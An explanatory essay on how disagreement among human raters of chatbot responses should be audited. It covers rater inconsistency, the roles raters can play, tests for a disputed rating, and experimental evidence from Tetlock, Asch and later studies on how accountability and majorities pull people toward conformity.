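Ghafouri and colleagues warned that some ratings reflect no real opinion. Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored chatbot responses or the harmfulness of prompts on 100-point scales. In the first, PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

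Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% showed no real preference and that another 32% probably showed a preference formed on the spot. One rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

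The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common large swings are. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researcher who compared them judged to be the same request in different words. In 281 cases where one person had rated both versions, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

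To find raters who were inconsistent more generally, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

Suppose a rater's harm scores have a standard deviation of 30 across all prompts but only 15 on privacy prompts. The ratio of the privacy variance to the overall variance is 15²/30², or 0.25, so this rater seems to have a fairly settled view of privacy. A ratio near 1 would mean that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

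The formula does not use other raters' scores, so filtering by this ratio is very different from filtering by agreement. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 5 when everyone else gives it a 90 has a ratio of zero, despite disagreeing with the others more than anyone else in the pool. A rater who usually sides with the majority can still have a high ratio.

When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the more consistent half of the raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other raters also makes the pool stricter.

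A flipped verdict isn't necessarily a correction. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. For example, questions about how a school records grades and which personal details it keeps on its pupils both concern privacy, but a careful rater might score them far apart. Some raters with high ratios may have been judging case by case, which could also explain why they were more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering on such measures improves a reward model.

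Dsouza and Kovatchev tested stability more directly in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). They had 33 computer science students score individual chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same responses in pairs. A student's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing between the same pair (59%).

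Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one of the formats, and outright reversals made up only about 12% of all comparisons. But the pairs that divided the students most sharply were mostly different in the two formats. A single dissenting rating is therefore weak evidence of a firm minority view, just as a single agreeing rating is weak evidence that the rater shares the majority's view.

### What the developer wants from a rater

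Raters can be wrong only relative to a standard, and developers use several. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters can have three distinct roles: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority of their own. The argument is philosophical, with no experiments, but it has practical consequences for auditing dissent.

In the first role, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater who departs from what the designers would have said has made a mistake, even if the rater thought carefully, and the designers may overrule it. But the reference answer then has to come from the designers. If four raters out of five misjudge what the designers want, auditors who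 check ratings against the majority will question the only rater who got it right.

Raters in the second role provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. If the question is whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, agreement among raters is useful because knowledgeable people tend to agree on the right answer. But a dissenter may know something the others don't, so a sensible auditor checks the dose and then corrects whichever ratings were wrong.

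When a developer wants to learn a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive, the spread of opinion is the finding. Coyne advises against using agreement statistics or reference answers to validate such ratings. Removing the dissenters would be like deleting the poll respondents who disagreed with the largest group. A rater can still make a mistake, for example by misreading the joke or giving a personal reaction when the instructions asked what most people would think.

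In the third role, the raters form a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count because the group represents the public, so a dissenting rating is a vote. Coyne allows that majority rule may be a fair way to settle the matter, but outvoting a rater is different from deleting the rater's vote. An auditor could check that all the voters understood the question and answered it themselves, but demanding reasons only from those who lost would be hard to justify. Few existing pools could fill this role anyway, because it requires a random or representative group, and developers usually choose raters for their skill or their agreement with the researchers.

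Coyne warns against combining the first and third roles. A company can't claim that its raters speak independently for the public if it removes them for disagreeing with it. Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but one careful rater might judge this by company policy and another by personal conviction. Their ratings would differ because they had answered different questions, so the instructions would need correcting before anyone's judgment did.

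### Four tests for a disputed rating

A developer who has decided what the raters are for can apply four tests to a disputed rating. Each test gives only partial evidence, and all four work equally well on ratings that agree with the reference answer.

If a reviewer can look up the answer or work it out, that answer determines whether a rating is correct, regardless of how many raters chose it. A rater can follow the instructions, think hard and still be wrong because of an outdated belief about a drug, for example. The developer should correct that rating, but has no reason to treat the rater as careless.

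**Does the rater repeat the judgment?** Chew, Eckman and colleagues explain what repetition can reveal in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). They treat a label as a sum:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + rater's stable tendency + momentary slip

If a rater changes an answer when the same item comes back weeks later, a momentary slip is likely. If the answer stays the same, a slip is less likely, but the rater may be biased, lack knowledge or hold a sound opinion. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who, for lack of medical expertise, marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times. For subjective tasks, they use a second version of the model in which the true label can differ between raters.

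A reviewer can sometimes find an inconsistency without repeating any ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts it as an error when the preferred response in a pair has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. If the same rater supplied both the preference and the grades, at least one of these labels is probably a mistake.

**Do similar people give similar ratings?** Random mistakes shouldn't cluster by age, culture or profession, so a cluster suggests that the dissent comes from a shared experience or belief, though it could also come from a shared misunderstanding. *GRASP* (2023) measures clustering by dividing agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

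The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with other raters is usually close to 1. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a ratio of 1.12 for Black raters, the only result for a single age, ethnic or gender group that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Their agreement with one another was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.23 with other raters. Most people in any group disagree with one another a good deal, and *Who and What?* (2026) finds that individual reactions to particular items may explain more of the variation than raters' characteristics. The absence of a cluster of raters who share a dissenting view is therefore only weak evidence against it, although finding one can support it.

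A rater's own record may be more informative. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of four annotators had written an explanation. The classifier was right 57% of the time when given one explanation and 96% of the time when given 50 by the same annotator, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that annotators have stable habits of labelling and explaining, though not that those habits are good. A reviewer can therefore learn more from ten similar dissents by one rater than from a single dissent.

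A reviewer can ask whether the rater's explanation addresses the question in the instructions and fits the text. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a procedure based on this idea to identify errors. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all of their own reasons for it.

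Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error, so mistakes were common among apparent differences of interpretation. The researchers deliberately chose items that had divided earlier annotators, and other material might contain fewer errors. Removing the errors still left many items with more than one label.

The annotators often judged their own reasons differently than their colleagues did. In one item, a text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether this contradicts a price of $5. One annotator said yes but later rejected the reason they had given, while two others accepted it. In other cases, an annotator stood by a reason that most of the others rejected. Peer review alone would have kept the label its own annotator no longer supported and removed the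 labels that annotators still defended. The procedure still isn't free of social influence, because annotators saw everyone else's reasons when they reread their own.

More basically, people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between two chatbot responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. On some trials, the page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised the wrong response. One had preferred an account linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then commended the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it contained factual errors. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater had it in mind when choosing. An irrelevant reason is a warning sign, but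 it may only mean that the rater explains things badly.

### Applying the tests to a drug dose and a political answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a healthy adult that it is safe to take 8 grams of paracetamol in a day. Four raters mark the answer as accurate and the fifth marks it as inaccurate. The first test is enough here, because a reviewer can confirm from the packet that the usual adult maximum is 4 grams a day. The fifth rater is right, and the other four need correcting.

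The remaining tests add little and could mislead. All five raters might repeat their answers a month later, because a false belief about a dose can be as stable as a true one. If nurses in the pool tended to reject the answer, the reviewer would have good reason to look up the dose, but the packet would still determine whether the answer was correct. The fifth rater's explanation is useful if it points the reviewer to the packet. An audit that only asked the dissenter to reconsider could end with all five raters approving a dangerous answer.

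The conscription case is harder. The fifth rater objected that the chatbot's answer discussed the military case at length and conscientious objection in half a sentence. A reviewer can check that description. If the answer actually spends three paragraphs on objectors, the fifth rater has misread it. If the description is right, the reviewer still has no source to consult on whether such an answer is balanced.

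Asking for a second rating is more useful here, especially if the text is changed. The reviewer could later show the rater a reversed version, in which objectors are covered at length and the army gets half a sentence. A rater who calls that version slanted too is applying a standard of balance, while one who calls it balanced may be rating the politics, which the instructions did not ask for. The four raters who approved the original should also see the reversed version, since they could be rating the politics too.

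Clustering can't help with only five people, but across many political questions the developer could see whether raters who have done military service, or who belong to pacifist churches, tend to differ from the rest. The stated reason passes the relevance test because the space given to each side bears directly on balance, while a reason like "I don't like the army" would fail.

If the fifth rating passes these checks, the next step depends on the rater's role. A company that wants raters to extend its own policy can decide that half a sentence is enough, tell all five raters, and change the label. If it instead wants to know what the public would consider balanced, or to give the public a say, it should record the result as four to one.

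## Does having to justify a judgment change the judgment?

A rater who expects to have to defend an unusual answer may submit a more ordinary one instead. The reviewer then can't test the dissenting judgment, because they never see it.

Psychologists call the pressure to justify one's views to others accountability. It does not always make people conform. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, proposed that the response depends on whether people know their audience's opinion and whether they have already taken a position. People want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to get it with little effort. If they know the audience's opinion and haven't yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt that opinion. If they don't know it, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them think harder. Once they have taken a position, they look for reasons they were right.

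Tetlock already had some evidence for the first two responses. In a 1983 experiment, people who expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards that person's position, and their thinking became no more complex. People who knew nothing about the listener's views did not shift their own, but they thought about the issues in more complex ways.

### An experiment on four policy issues

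In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three predictions together. They randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty.

Participants in two groups believed their answers were confidential and would go to researchers at another institution. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. In each condition, one group wrote down its thoughts on the issues before giving its opinions, and the other gave its opinions first.

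Participants gave their opinions on seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise, which the researchers scored so that higher numbers were more liberal. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A response that only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while one that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected listener | Opinion (thoughts first) | Opinion (opinion first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Complexity (opinion first) |
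|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, a liberal listener moved the average opinion 0.69 points to the left and a conservative one moved it 0.43 points to the right. Most participants leaned liberal, which may be why the conservative listener moved them less. Even with that listener, their average stayed on the liberal side of the midpoint, so they moderated their opinions more than they reversed them. A listener with unknown views hardly changed their opinions but made their thinking noticeably more complex.

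Participants who gave their opinions first responded defensively. Their written thoughts were less complex when they expected to justify themselves than when they didn't, regardless of what they knew about the listener.

The opinion-first participants also knew about the conversation and the listener's politics before they gave an opinion, but they did not shift significantly, which Tetlock and colleagues had not expected. If conforming were automatic, they should have shifted about as much as the others. It seems people needed time to think about an issue from the listener's side. Those who wrote their thoughts first and expected a liberal listener listed more liberal thoughts than the unaccountable group (2.00 on average, against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). Controlling for these thoughts reduced the shift in opinion but did not eliminate it.

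Some participants may therefore have partly persuaded themselves, while others just said what the listener would like to hear. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that people sometimes move towards an audience's view without realizing it. He uses "elastic-band shifts" for cases where they return to their old view after the audience has gone. A rater counts as switching only if they still hold their old view.

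### Is it the demand for reasons or the other person's opinion?

Every group in this experiment that learned the listener's politics also had to justify its judgments. The shift could therefore have come partly from learning what someone else thought, which can change people's judgments even when nobody asks them for reasons.

Two experiments on performance ratings suggest different answers. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), undergraduates expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors. The study included a control group for shifts in judgment, and that group's results raised doubts about Tetlock's conclusion that accountability causes such shifts.

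*The social context of accountability* supports Tetlock. In this experiment, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for accurate ratings. Participants who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave harsher, less accurate ratings than those who were only accountable, those who only knew the view, and those who were neither accountable nor aware of it.

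A demand for reasons can also protect independence, as Quinn and Schlenker found in 2002. They focused participants on either getting along with others or being accurate, then gave them a business decision to make. Each participant learned which solution another group member favoured, and that solution was a poor one. Some expected to explain their own decision to that person. Participants who were focused on accuracy and expected to explain themselves resisted the suggestion and made better decisions. The others tended to conform, including those who were focused on accuracy but did not have to explain their decision.

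That decision had better and worse answers, as the paracetamol case does. In the conscription case, a rater who wants to be accurate has nothing like the paracetamol packet to check an answer against. A developer could still tell raters that accuracy matters more than agreement, but they may not believe it if the developer measures their accuracy by how often they agree.

### Raters who expect a supervisor to check their work

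Research on performance appraisal resembles chatbot rating more closely than research on political opinions does, because participants judge someone's work and expect a superior to look at the result. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, had female students watch a 15-minute video of a teaching assistant's lecture and rate it. All of them expected to meet the teaching assistant afterwards. Some also expected a faculty member to review their ratings, and others expected to explain their ratings to the faculty member in person. Fredholm's instructions did not include the faculty member's opinion of the lecture.

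Making students more accountable to the faculty member brought the overall level of their ratings closer to the target scores and improved their memory of what the lecturer had done. The memory result is easier to interpret, since the video shows what happened. The target scores were the average ratings of 12 graduate students, so a student could look inaccurate just by having different standards.

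In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 undergraduates watch videos of employees at work and rate their performance. Some learned that earlier ratings had been too low, too high or unfair to women, so they knew which ratings their organisation wanted. Others learned nothing about earlier ratings. Some expected to justify their ratings to the experimenter, and the rest rated anonymously.

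Fredholm recounts that the accountable participants paid closer attention and took more and better notes. The most accurate ratings came from accountable participants who did not know what ratings the organisation wanted. Those who did know were more likely than anonymous participants to give the desired ratings, except when the aim was to raise women's ratings. This may be because raising only the women's scores would have been hard to justify.

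Answering to someone with unknown views does not reliably improve judgment. In *The social context of accountability*, raters who were accountable but did not know the supervisor's view did not think in more complex ways. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The exceptions require that people respect the audience, don't know its views, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review research on when accountability reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. They warn that people who see an audience's attempt to influence them as illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or disengage from the task.

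People can also guess what an audience wants without being told. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students acted as supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. They rated poor work more leniently if they expected to give the subordinate feedback, even when they had not seen the subordinate's self-rating. Presumably they could guess that the subordinate would prefer a good rating.

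### Explaining a method or answering for a result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turns out to be right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability. People who answer for their methods tend to search for information more thoroughly than people who answer for results, and they are less likely to persist with a failing investment.

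Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants accountable for their methods did not know which methods the evaluators considered good, while those accountable for results often knew the standard they had to meet, such as an expert's judgment. The difference between the groups may therefore come as much from whether they knew the evaluators' standards as from whether they were accountable for methods or results. Employees usually know which methods their employer approves of, and Patil and colleagues expect heavy-handed process accountability to make employees follow those methods even when the methods are poor.

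An audit triggered by disagreement holds raters accountable for both their results and their reasoning. A mismatched rating prompts the audit, and the reviewer then asks for the reasoning behind the rating.

The wording of the request may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views", which sounds like an interrogation, with "help us to understand why you see things as you do", which sounds like curiosity. They think it plausible that such signals change how people respond, but say that researchers have not fully investigated the effects. If an audit contacts only dissenters, even a friendly message reveals to the rater that their answer was unusual.

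Making everyone explain their judgments has its own risks, because extra thought can make a judgment worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict another student's grades from how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, for example that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. These facts made predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions. Those participants used more of the information but were no better at recognizing which parts were useful. A rater who has to write a reason for every choice might similarly give too much weight to a minor feature of a chatbot's answer.

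### What the findings predict for the fifth rater

Suppose the rater in the conscription case knows before starting that disagreeing with the majority leads to a review. The rule does not reveal the majority's answer, but the rater may guess it from earlier feedback or the tone of the instructions. To that extent, the rater knows the audience's view, and based on the experiments we would expect the rater's judgment to move somewhat towards it.

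Raters can have an incentive to match the majority even if they can only guess what it will say. Suppose a rater thinks the chatbot's answer is slanted but sees a 70% chance that the majority will call it balanced. Marking it as slanted then carries a 70% risk of a review, while marking it as balanced carries a 30% risk. If the platform asked everyone for reasons, or chose people at random, the risk would be the same for either rating.

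The participants in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment expected a conversation with their listener whatever opinion they gave, so shifting toward the listener's view could make it easier but not prevent it. If disagreement triggers the audit, a rater who correctly guesses the majority answer avoids the conversation altogether. This gives raters another reason to conform, and it could also reduce the benefit of not knowing the audience's views. Participants who did not know their listener's views had to prepare for objections, whereas a rater can try to avoid objections by choosing the answer the majority seems most likely to give.

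The order in which raters choose and explain could also affect their choices. Raters who read two responses and immediately click on one resemble the participants who gave their opinions first, whose opinions did not shift significantly. A form that asks for written reasons before the choice is closer to the condition in which people did shift. If raters can guess the expected answer, such a form might increase conformity even though it is meant to encourage thought.

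Suppose the rater has marked the answer as slanted and a reviewer asks why. The rater has taken a position and, going by the experiments, will defend it. The explanation will probably be more one-sided than the rater's thinking had been, and it may leave out doubts that would have helped the reviewer. This is another reason to be cautious about explanations, in addition to Wu's finding that people readily explain choices they never made.

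The prediction is less clear if the reviewer lets the rater change the answer. Changing it may be the quickest way to end the exchange. But Tetlock describes an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put more resources into a failing policy, and did so most when they had little job security and faced a sceptical board. Contract raters often have little job security too, so some might defend a rating they would otherwise have corrected.

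The larger risk may come with the next political question. The rater has learned from the reviewer's message that the majority called the conscription answer balanced, and so has a better idea of what the audience wants. Since the rater hasn't yet taken a position on the new answer, the theory predicts a shift towards the expected majority. The opposite is also possible, because someone who has just defended a strict standard of balance in writing may want to apply it consistently. Tetlock and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this, because nobody in it was challenged on one issue before moving on to another.

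Raters would probably differ in how they responded to an audit. *Conformist Opinion Shift as an Accommodation-Motivated Cognitive Experience in Strong and Weak Situations* (Leung, Au and Chiu, 2014) reports two experiments in which people with a strong motivation to accommodate others readily moved towards a group's opinion when they expected to discuss an issue with those who disagreed. An audit might therefore lead the more accommodating dissenters to conform while the stubborn ones kept dissenting, whether or not the stubborn ones had better reasons.

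### How far do the findings apply to chatbot ratings?

Rating a chatbot is very different from telling a stranger one's views on the death penalty. A rater may never meet the reviewer, may not care much whether a shorter answer is better than a longer one, and has written instructions to follow. Most of the experiments used students who participated once or twice, whereas a paid rater may make hundreds of similar judgments.

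Some of these differences suggest a weaker effect. Fredholm summarizes an experiment by Klimoski and Inks in which raters who expected to give feedback face to face were significantly more lenient than raters who were not accountable. A written query is a milder form of accountability, and in Fredholm's own study, stronger accountability had a larger effect on memory. Other differences could make the effect stronger. A student in an experiment risks an awkward conversation, while a rater may lose unpaid time and perhaps future work.

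The tendency to move towards a known preference also appears outside politics, so the objection does not explain it away. Raters of an interviewer moved towards a supervisor's negative view, and Mero and Motowidlo's participants gave the ratings they believed the organisation wanted. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) extends the evidence to working professionals. In a simulated meeting about advertising copy, staff from several agencies did not always emphasise the most accurate information when they were accountable, and could also favour information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

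None of these results can be used to calculate a suppression rate. The 0.69-point shift towards a liberal listener is a difference between group averages, so everyone could have moved by 0.69 points, or one person in five could have moved by about three and a half points while the rest didn't move. If raters had to choose between "balanced" and "slanted", the first pattern would change only the answers of people who were nearly undecided, while the second could reverse some firmly held judgments.

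## How far do people move toward a majority, and when does a minority hold out or prevail?

Many conformity experiments count individual answers, so they can show how many people gave up a firm view, which group averages can't. The experiments also show that people move toward a majority even when nobody asks them for reasons.

Suppose the fifth rater in the conscription case learns that the other four called the chatbot's answer balanced, and changes "slanted" to "balanced". The rater may have decided that four people are more likely to be right than one, or may still think the answer is slanted but not want to look difficult. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these motives their usual names. The first is informational influence, where a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. The second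 is normative influence, where a person tries to meet others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. The two often occur together.

Only normative influence produces switching, because a persuaded rater is reporting a sincere judgment. But even when the rater is persuaded, the fifth rating no longer gives the developer independent evidence.

### Asch's experiments with lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a male college student in a group and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The student heard all but one of their answers before giving his own.

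Across 123 students, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 rounds followed the majority. About a quarter of the students never gave in, while a few gave in nearly every time. Most answers were independent, though textbooks tend to present the results as evidence of conformity. The British Psychological Society describes a review of 20 textbooks in which 14 gave the share of answers that followed the majority and only one gave the larger share that did not. None mentioned that 95% of the students defied the majority at least once.

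In interviews afterwards, some students who had given in said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others who had given in saw their disagreement as a sign of a personal deficiency that they had to hide. Some of the independent students also came to believe that the majority was right, but thought it was their duty to report what they saw. A developer who wants raters' own judgments needs raters to behave like this last group.

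Asch then varied the size of the majority:

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, three opponents swayed students nearly as much as larger majorities did, so five raters per item are enough to form a majority of that size.

Students followed the majority only a quarter as often when they had one ally who gave correct answers. Even a dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced students' errors to 9%. If the ally joined the majority after six rounds, students then gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally instead left the room for an appointment.

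### Does answering in private remove the pressure?

Chatbot raters rarely give their answers aloud in front of a group. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested a situation closer to theirs, in which 14 students doing a line-matching task heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the rate when students answered aloud, and nobody followed the majority when it chose the line furthest from the correct length.

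These answers were hidden only from the other students. Thirteen of the 14 assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this made no difference, but Asch gave this claim little weight because people in his experiments generally underestimated how much the situation affected them. Raters whose answers go only to a reviewer are in a similar position, except that they usually don't hear the majority first.

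Deutsch and Gerard found a smaller benefit from privacy. Their participants judged lines in 24 rounds in which three other people appeared to give the same wrong answer. They made an average of 7.08 errors when they sat with the others and spoke aloud, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. Some participants in the private condition didn't realize that the others couldn't identify their answers, so full anonymity might have helped more.

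Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, compared public and private answers from the same 21 women. Each woman judged the shade of a square on a scale from 0 to 100 after three confederates gave answers about 15 points off. The women's answers moved about 4.3 points towards the confederates' when spoken aloud, but only 1.5 points when typed. About a third of the movement therefore remained in private, much as in Asch's experiment. The sample was too small to establish whether normative influence was the larger part of the movement.

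Two of Deutsch and Gerard's other variations are relevant to how a developer organises a rater pool. In one, they told participants behind the partitions that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Following a wrong majority could only hurt the group's chances, but average errors rose to 12.47. Seven of the 15 participants mentioned feeling obliged to the others, which no one had mentioned when there was no prize. Apparently, a shared target can make people more likely to follow a majority, even when the target rewards accuracy.

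In the other variation, participants wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. Errors behind the partitions fell to about 1.4, even when participants left the sheet unsigned and later threw it away. When they wrote on an erasable pad that only they would see, errors fell less, to 3.9. A rater who has submitted a rating has made a similar commitment, which may make that rating harder to shift but doesn't cover the next item.

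Deutsch and Gerard also found that people conformed more when they had to judge the lines from memory. Those who started with this harder version made more errors over the whole session than those who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). The researchers suggest that giving in once when unsure makes it easier to give in again. If that holds for chatbot ratings, a rater who defers on a confusing item may go on to defer on clearer ones.

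### Later replications and political questions

Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis, *Culture and Conformity*, covered 133 studies from 17 countries that used line tasks like Asch's. Conformity was generally higher in more collectivist countries, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) gives an average error rate of 25% for the meta-analysis's 44 strict replications, well below Asch's figure. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, described in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students conformed more to a majority from their own group. A rater who knows nothing about the other four may be less affected by group membership.

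For their replication, Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and placed each with five confederates. Participants gave wrong answers on 33% of the rounds in which the confederates were wrong. In a second group, which earned one Swiss franc per correct answer, the rate was 25%.

Paying people for accuracy can reduce conformity or increase it. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a chance to win $20 cut conformity by about half on easy questions but increased it on hard ones. In another experiment, by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 online participants answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and they chose that answer more often when paid for correct answers. Both results make sense if people treat the majority as evidence, since someone who wants to be right but is unsure has good reason to follow others.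 A payment for accuracy can therefore strengthen informational influence.

The Bern participants also answered five political questions after hearing four of the confederates all say yes or all say no. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

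Nobody in the experiment answered these questions alone, so the gap doesn't directly show how many people gave up their own view. It can be turned into an estimate with one assumption. Let p be the share of people who would say yes if asked alone, and let s be the share of those who disagree with the group who give in, whichever way the group leans. Then:

share saying yes when the group says yes = p + (1 − p)s

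share saying yes when the group says no = p(1 − s)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives s, the share of people who gave in when they disagreed with the group. For trade unions, s is about 43%, and about 51% of people would have said yes if asked alone. The average of s over the five questions is 38%.

This is the closest these experiments come to a suppression rate for contested questions, but it is probably too high for a rater pool. The participants spoke aloud in a room, right after hearing the others. Some may also have had no real opinion on how much power the employers' association should have, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues raised about ratings. People without an opinion can follow the group without suppressing anything.

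### Following strangers online

Online experiments come closer to raters' working conditions, since raters sit at their own screens and rarely know one another. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, asked 450 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether a jar held more or fewer than 350 sweets. The workers then saw ten made-up answers, presented as other people's, and had two chances to revise their own. They earned more for correct answers.

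When most of the ten disagreed with them, 30% of workers changed their answer, compared with 7% when the ten were evenly split and 4% when most agreed. The size of the majority mattered most near unanimity. More than half of workers changed their answer when nine of the ten disagreed, but fewer than a quarter did in any other condition.

The workers facing nine opponents had one ally, who gave them much less protection than a single ally did in Asch's experiment. A likely reason is that the number of sweets in a jar is hard to judge by eye, so the answers of nine strangers are real evidence. These workers had little reason to fear disapproval, and many who changed their answers were probably persuaded, so the 30% is not an estimate of switching.

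The difference between 30% and 4% tends to make majorities grow. Suppose 14 people out of 20 give one answer and 6 give the other. At those rates, about 1.8 people leave the minority and 0.6 leave the majority, so the majority gains about one person. Becker and colleagues give a formula for the point at which the two flows balance:

final majority share = rate of leaving the minority / (rate of leaving the minority + rate of leaving the majority)

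With rates of 30% and 4%, the majority stops growing at about 88%. This is a rough estimate, since both rates change with the size of the majority. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, and a wrong majority can grow in the same way as a right one.

Becker and colleagues then ran the experiment with real groups of 20. Groups that started with a correct majority gained an average of 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, and those that started with a wrong one lost an average of 6.3. In one group, a wrong majority of 53% grew to 74%. People who started with the wrong answer were more likely to revise it than people who started with the right one (21% against 13%), but this wasn't enough to correct most groups with a wrong majority.

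Merely labeling an answer as popular has a weaker effect. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, had online workers choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots were in a picture. Workers chose the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% when it was labeled the most popular. If the label drove no one away from the top answer, it won over about one in seven of those who would otherwise have chosen the bottom one.

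The label was always on the top answer, so the experiment can't show whether it would work elsewhere on the page, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, showed workers answers to questions about English with made-up popularity scores. The scores drew more choices to the answers at the top, but had a negligible effect once the researchers controlled for position. Unlike a dissenter who gets a reviewer's message, workers in these two experiments hadn't committed to an answer before they saw the popularity information and weren't told that they were in a minority.

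### How a minority changes minds

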